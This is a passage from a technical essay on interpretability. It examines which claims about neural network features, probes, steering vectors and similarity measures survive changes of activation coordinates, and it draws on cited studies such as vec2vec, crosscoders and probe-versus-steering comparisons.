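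The objection does not make the theorem false. Balestriero and LeCun's general statement allows pairs that connect different but related scenes, and such pairs can make the solution unique. Real captions are also vague enough to fit several scenes, but this breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, that each input determines its scene. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that better pairs improve agreement, but not that the representations are the same up to a rotation.

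If a rotation relates two networks with k dimensions, k linearly independent pairs of activations determine it, and k − 1 pairs determine it up to a reflection. Li points out that one rotation common to all the networks remains free, however many networks and pairs we add. Even if something else fixes the axes, paired data cannot determine their order. The unknown order doesn't matter if we only want a list of features, but the common rotation still does.

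Fixing the axes takes a different kind of information, such as knowing that the features are independent and non-Gaussian, as ICA assumes. If the features' distributions also differ in shape, we can match features between networks without paired inputs. In Li's simulations with three features, this matched every feature correctly, but accuracy fell to 31 percent, about chance, when all the distributions had the same shape. The signs remain unknown unless we know the true value of each feature for some input.

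### Comparing activations through anchors

Relative representations avoid estimating a map. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. If one network is a rotated copy of another, the lists of similarities are identical. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that the first part of one network can then be joined to the last part of another without further training, even when their architectures differ. This also works across languages when the anchors are translated texts.

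A general linear map does not preserve cosine similarities. If the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to them. Doubling the first coordinate in the activation and both anchors changes these to 0.83 and 0.55. Whitening both networks' activations on the same inputs would remove this problem, since the two sets of activations would then differ only by a rotation.

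Each coordinate of a relative representation measures similarity to a particular anchor. But the researcher chooses the anchors, and a different choice gives different coordinates. The method makes two networks comparable, but it doesn't identify the directions either of them uses.

### Translation without pairs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aligns text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, without giving any passage to both models. Its method, vec2vec, uses one small network per model to map that model's vectors into a shared space, and another to map them back out. Training pairs these networks with a classifier that learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the networks learn to produce translations that it misclassifies. A vector translated to the other model's space and back must return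 to its original position, and translation must preserve the dot products between vectors.

For most experiments, they trained on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated the vectors of new passages and looked for each one's true counterpart among 8,192 candidates.

| Translation | Counterpart is the closest candidate | The same, without translating | Average cosine with counterpart |
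|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 0% | 0.81 |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 0% | 0.75 |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 0.92 |
| CLIP to Granite | 72% | – | 0.74 |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | – | 0.62 |

A high average cosine does not guarantee that translated vectors can be matched to the right counterparts. On medical records, translations from GTR to E5 had an average cosine of 0.82, but the closest candidate was correct only 1 percent of the time. Training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs for each pair of models. When GTE to GTR translation was trained on 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, 1 percent of the matches were correct, compared with 81 percent for 50,000 vectors.

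Vectors from different networks can be aligned without known pairs only if the cloud they form has a recognisable shape. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) illustrates this with nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel. Turning the wheel by one step preserves all distances between hues, so distances cannot determine which hue in one network corresponds to which in another. In a simulation, 64 times as much searching reduced the average error only from 0.638 to 0.623.

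Changing the colours worked much better. Xu and Kanan took 93 representations from vision models, split each one's units in half, and tried to align the halves using only distances. The alignment went badly wrong in 75 percent of cases with the evenly spaced hues, compared with 2 percent with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

Passages of text are unlikely to be as symmetrical as a colour wheel, which may be why vec2vec works. But it aligns embedding spaces only relative to each other. If we rotated the shared space, we could adjust the networks that map into and out of it to compensate, and every translation would stay the same. The axes of the shared space are therefore arbitrary, even if the space itself is universal.

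### One dictionary for several models

Crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders are designed to find shared features directly. A crosscoder represents the activations of two models on the same input as D₁z and D₂z, with one sparse code z for both, so each feature has a direction in each model. Stacking the two equations gives an ordinary dictionary-learning problem with longer vectors.

A second model that is an exact linear copy of the first does not resolve any ambiguous codes, because any combination of feature directions that cancels in the first model also cancels in the copy.

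Adding a second model can help if it packs the same features differently. Suppose the first model stores three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that equal amounts of all three cancel. The second stores them along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where equal amounts add up to (2, 2). No nonzero combination cancels in both models, so together they determine the code once we know the directions. Finding the directions still depends on sparsity, and a crosscoder's sparsity objective can favour the same split or merged features in both models.

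### Agreement and common causes

A direction that reappears in separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one random initialization, but it may still reflect something else the networks share.

In the fourth row of the vec2vec table, the vectors from Stella and GTE matched perfectly before any translation. Both models are built on the language model BERT and presumably inherited its coordinates, as the fine-tuned models in Sweeney's comparisons did. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that a model with a different origin would use the same directions.

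The translations between GTR and Granite are better evidence, because these models have different architectures and training data. But both learned to place similar texts close together, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and type of data. Translation was much less reliable for CLIP, which also learned from images. Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA and a next-word predictor on the same collection of texts, and the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to agree with DINOv2 about as well as the next-word predictor did after 900 million. Li cautions that the comparison rests on a single checkpoint, but the objective clearly matters, as does the world the texts describe.

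How much two networks agree also depends on the inputs. With the same models in Xu and Kanan's experiment, the median distance between two models' representations (one minus a rank correlation) was 0.555 for the evenly spaced hues and 0.101 for the colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

Adding networks does not remove an error they all share, such as the mixed direction ICA finds when most formal texts are legal ones. Networks trained on text in which formality and legal content vary separately would be a better test than more networks trained on the original text. A direction found in only one network may still be real, like the neurons for particular kinds of car in Cammarata's larger image classifiers.

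## Which claims about features survive a change of coordinates?

A claim about a network's features can depend on coordinates that the network's behaviour does not determine. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation h measures how French a text is and the second measures how formal it is, so that h = (3, 2) represents a very French and fairly formal text. If the next step only multiplies h by a matrix W, we can replace h with Dh, where D has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and replace W with WD⁻¹. The activation becomes (5, 2), but the output stays the same because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

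A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so it becomes Dv. A probe w scores a property of an activation h as wᵀh. To give the same score in the new coordinates, the probe must become D⁻ᵀw, because (D⁻ᵀw)ᵀDh = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = wᵀh. The same cancellation preserves wᵀv, which is how much adding v to h changes the probe's score.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
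| Activation | (3, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Steering vector for Frenchness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Steering vector for formality | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe for Frenchness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for formality | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Scores for Frenchness and formality | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Angle between the steering vectors | 90° | 45° |

The two features are no longer perpendicular, but steering towards formality still does not change the Frenchness score, since (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. The change of coordinates therefore preserves the claim that we can change one property without the other, but not the claim that their directions are perpendicular.

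Each probe equals its matching steering vector in the original coordinates, but in the new ones, adding the Frenchness probe (1, −1) to an activation raises the Frenchness score by 2 and lowers the formality score by 1. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a type mismatch. For the last layer, they propose adding the probe to the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors instead, then finding the activation that produces the new average. Output vectors transform the same way as probes, so the result does not depend on the coordinates. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs like "maintain" to "maintains", ordinary addition moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, but their method did not.

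### Reading a concept and changing it

The best probe and the best steering vector can differ even in fixed coordinates. Suppose a concept raises both coordinates of an activation by 1, but variation from other sources gives the first coordinate a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Δμ, is (1, 1). A good probe should rely mostly on the first coordinate because it is less noisy. If the two groups are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the most accurate linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, which here is (1, 1/9), about 39 degrees from Δμ.

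*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. A filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the activations gives a pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this conversion to 150 probes on two language models. The median cosine between the pattern and Δμ was 0.99, as the algebra predicts for an ideal probe, but the median cosine between the pattern and the probe was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

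This conversion is consistent under every invertible map because the covariance supplies the missing inner product. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that no rule using the probe alone can be consistent in this way. The covariance depends on the choice of texts.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. They used the formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which gives a direction close to the ideal probe when λ is small and approaches the direction of Δμ as λ grows. They compared these directions in three language models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was.

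For truthfulness, directions near the best probe scored a random true answer above a random false one about 96 percent of the time, but steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as Δμ. In Gemma, Δμ still steered the model even though it scored only 60 percent as a probe, where guessing gives 50. The results for sentiment were less stable. In the main test, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, but the steering advantage of Δμ over directions near the best probe grew when probing and steering used the same texts.

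The different transformation rules also matter when moving directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted separate linear maps in each direction between the activations of every pair of models. A steering vector should be moved with the forward map, and a probe with the transpose of the reverse map, which takes the place of D⁻ᵀ. The table shows how well each moved direction performed, as a fraction of the performance of the target model's own direction.

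| Truthfulness direction | Moved with its own rule | Moved with the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Probe, Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Steering vector, LLaMA to Gemma | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Steering vector, Gemma to LLaMA | 0.62 | −0.13 |

If D is a rotation, D⁻ᵀ equals D and the two rules agree. In 10 of 12 cases, moving a probe with the best-fitting rotation worked about as well as using the correct rule, so a rotation preserves much of what makes a probe work, even though it leaves out stretching.

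A sparse autoencoder needs both rules, because its encoder reads features and its decoder writes them. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used different maps to transfer the encoder and decoder from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Starting from the transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to train a good one on the larger model by 30 to 50 percent.

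### Why a penalty ties a probe to its coordinates

Under a change of coordinates D, the covariance Σ becomes DΣDᵀ and the mean difference Δμ becomes DΔμ. The probe direction Σ⁻¹Δμ therefore becomes D⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, which keeps the probe's outputs the same. Adding λI to Σ breaks this rule unless D is a rotation or reflection, because λI stays the same when Σ changes.

For example, let Σ be the identity, Δμ = (1, 1) and λ = 1. The penalised probe is then (0.5, 0.5). If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and fit the probe again, we get (0.099, 0.5). In the original coordinates this is (0.99, 0.5), so the probe now weights the first coordinate about twice as heavily as the second, although both are equally informative. Its accuracy falls slightly, from 76 to 75 percent.

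Researchers usually need a penalty because they have fewer examples than the activation has dimensions, which leaves Σ without an inverse. The same λ can also have very different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker therefore expressed λ as a multiple of the average variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

### Sorting the common measurements

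We can sort measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them the same. In the table, the penalty on the probe is proportional to the sum of its squared weights.

| Measurement | Any invertible linear map | Rotation or reflection | Signed permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe, no penalty | Same | Same | Same |
| Canonical correlations (CCA) | Same | Same | Same |
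| Accuracy of a penalised linear probe | Can change | Same | Same |
| Linear CKA | Can change | Same | Same |
| Cosine similarity, nearest neighbours | Can change | Same | Same |
| Number of nonzero coordinates | Can change | Can change | Same |
| List of the ten most active neurons | Can change | Can change | Can change |

A list of neurons does not survive even relabelling, the mildest change of coordinates, because the names on the list change. When Sweeney relabelled a model's coordinates and converted its steering vectors to match, the steering effects stayed the same, but the top-ten lists from before and after had no coordinates in common.

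Canonical correlations, like the cross-ratio, survive every transformation in the ambiguity, but only when they are calculated from the full activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that a common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions that vary least, and a linear map can change which directions vary least. Roeder and colleagues also discarded directions first when they compared GPT-2 models, so this problem affects their comparison.

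Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each model's average activation, then takes the dot product between the model's activations for every pair of inputs. It measures how similar the two models' tables of dot products are. Rotating a model's activations leaves its dot products unchanged, but stretching the activations can change them.

Ignoring more changes of coordinates can make a similarity measure less useful. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the activations in any two networks will usually be linearly independent, so some invertible map will match them perfectly and CCA will find no difference, even if one network is untrained. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that CKA found consistent relationships between the layers of separately trained image classifiers, whereas CCA and SVCCA did not. CKA gives more weight to directions with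 more variance, so the amount a network stretches each direction is apparently useful information about the network.

CKA can also miss differences that matter. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the example of applying the same pixel shuffle to every image. The shuffle rotates or reflects the space of images, so it leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial structure that many image networks rely on.

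### How far can cosine similarity move?

In Cain's image classifiers, cosine similarities between activations changed by an average of 0.13 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.05 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' predictions stayed the same.

Cain also reports that about 28 percent of nearest neighbours changed. That figure is the share of distinct neighbours in the two lists that appear in only one of them, so each replacement counts twice, once for the neighbour lost and once for the one gained. The corresponding overlap of 0.72 means that about 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, or 16 percent, were different.

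The size of the effect depends on the transformation. On CIFAR-10, a rotation changed no input's nearest neighbour, while a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed it for 37 percent of inputs. Cain chose these transformations, so the results show what is possible but not how much separately trained networks differ.

Training itself can leave the choice of coordinates open in recommender systems. Many of these systems represent each user and item as a vector and predict the user's interest from their dot product. If two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores for a user with the vector (2, 1) are 3 and 1. Dividing the second coordinate of each film by 10 and multiplying the user's by 10 leaves both scores the same, but changes the cosine between the films from 0 to 0.98. Multiplying the films' second coordinates by 10 and dividing the user's by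 10 also preserves the scores, but changes the cosine to −0.98.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that one common training objective for these systems permits any such rescaling, because it depends only on the product of the two sets of vectors. When there are as many dimensions as items, one permitted solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common objective penalises the lengths of the user and item vectors separately. It permits only rotations, which don't change the cosines, so it determines them. Steck and colleagues add that these cosines may still not be the best measure of how similar two items are.

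Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective, and that requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale. Normalising the vectors after training does not remove it, because the earlier rescaling has already changed their directions.

Like the argument for activations on a sphere, this one requires enough variety among the items. Scaled to length 1, the two films become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If we multiply the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5, both films still have length 1, but the cosine between them changes from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling. Bouhsine's proof omits this exception, though it is unlikely to arise in a system with thousands of varied items.

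### Working inside one fixed model

The freedom to change coordinates is irrelevant to claims about interventions on a single trained model, because its weights are fixed. If an experiment shows that adding v makes the model more formal, adding Dv would have the same effect in the same network stored in other coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, accept that the coordinates of a frozen model cannot be changed, because doing so requires changing the next layer's weights.

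Even so, a standard intervention can have different effects in different coordinates. To remove a feature, researchers often subtract the activation's perpendicular projection onto the feature's direction. In the original coordinates of the French example, removing Frenchness from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2), so the scores are 0 and 2, as intended. In the new coordinates, the same method turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), which has a Frenchness score of −2. The error arises because the method uses one vector as both the probe and the steering vector. Subtracting (wᵀh / wᵀv)v from the activation h, where w is the probe and v is the steering vector, gives a Frenchness score of 0 in both coordinate systems.

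The cosine between a truthfulness direction in one model and a truthfulness direction in another has no meaning until we choose a map between the two models' activation spaces. We don't need a map to compare how well probes on the two models classify the same texts.

Claims about angles are harder to judge, because angles can be arbitrary inside an attention head but are much less so in a residual stream with RMSNorm. Even a well-defined angle can show that two concepts are unrelated only if we have a reason to think that angles reflect meaning, such as the one behind the causal inner product.

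### Is a steering vector the only one that works?

Successful steering shows that a direction can change a behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that it can't show that the model represents the behaviour along that direction alone. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in an activation affects the output scores. If Jv₀ = 0, then small changes along v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the scores, so no behavioural test that uses small changes can distinguish them.

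To test this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting texts similarly, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

Their other measurements don't support the claim that the added vectors have no effect on the output. In Llama, adding a vector as long as v changed the next-token scores 54 to 84 percent as much as v did, and in Qwen it changed them 85 to 105 percent as much. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more, which they emphasise, but it also moves the activation about √2 times as far. Even if every direction mattered equally, we would therefore expect an added vector to change the scores about 0.71 times as much as the replacement does. In Qwen,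 it changed them 0.67 to 0.73 times as much.

They also estimate that Llama uses only 57 of its 4,096 dimensions at one layer. The estimate comes from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from J. If each prompt supplies one activation, the sample can span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95 percent of the space would look unused in any model with 4,096 dimensions.

The weaker result that many different vectors can change a trait by similar amounts still holds, and it is useful. Sadeghi and Becker found a clearer case when they moved sentiment directions from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma. The moved vectors were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own steering vector, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but still had 72 and 70 percent of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

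Some concepts may not have a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that different training examples can give different directions for the same behaviour, and the average of those directions then describes the behaviour poorly. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42 percent of the variation in direction to real differences in how a concept appears in different contexts, which one vector cannot capture.

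Conversely, one vector can correspond to several combinations of concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves that this must happen when a model has more concept directions than dimensions. With the three directions 120 degrees apart, for example, steering along the first two at once is the same as steering against the third.
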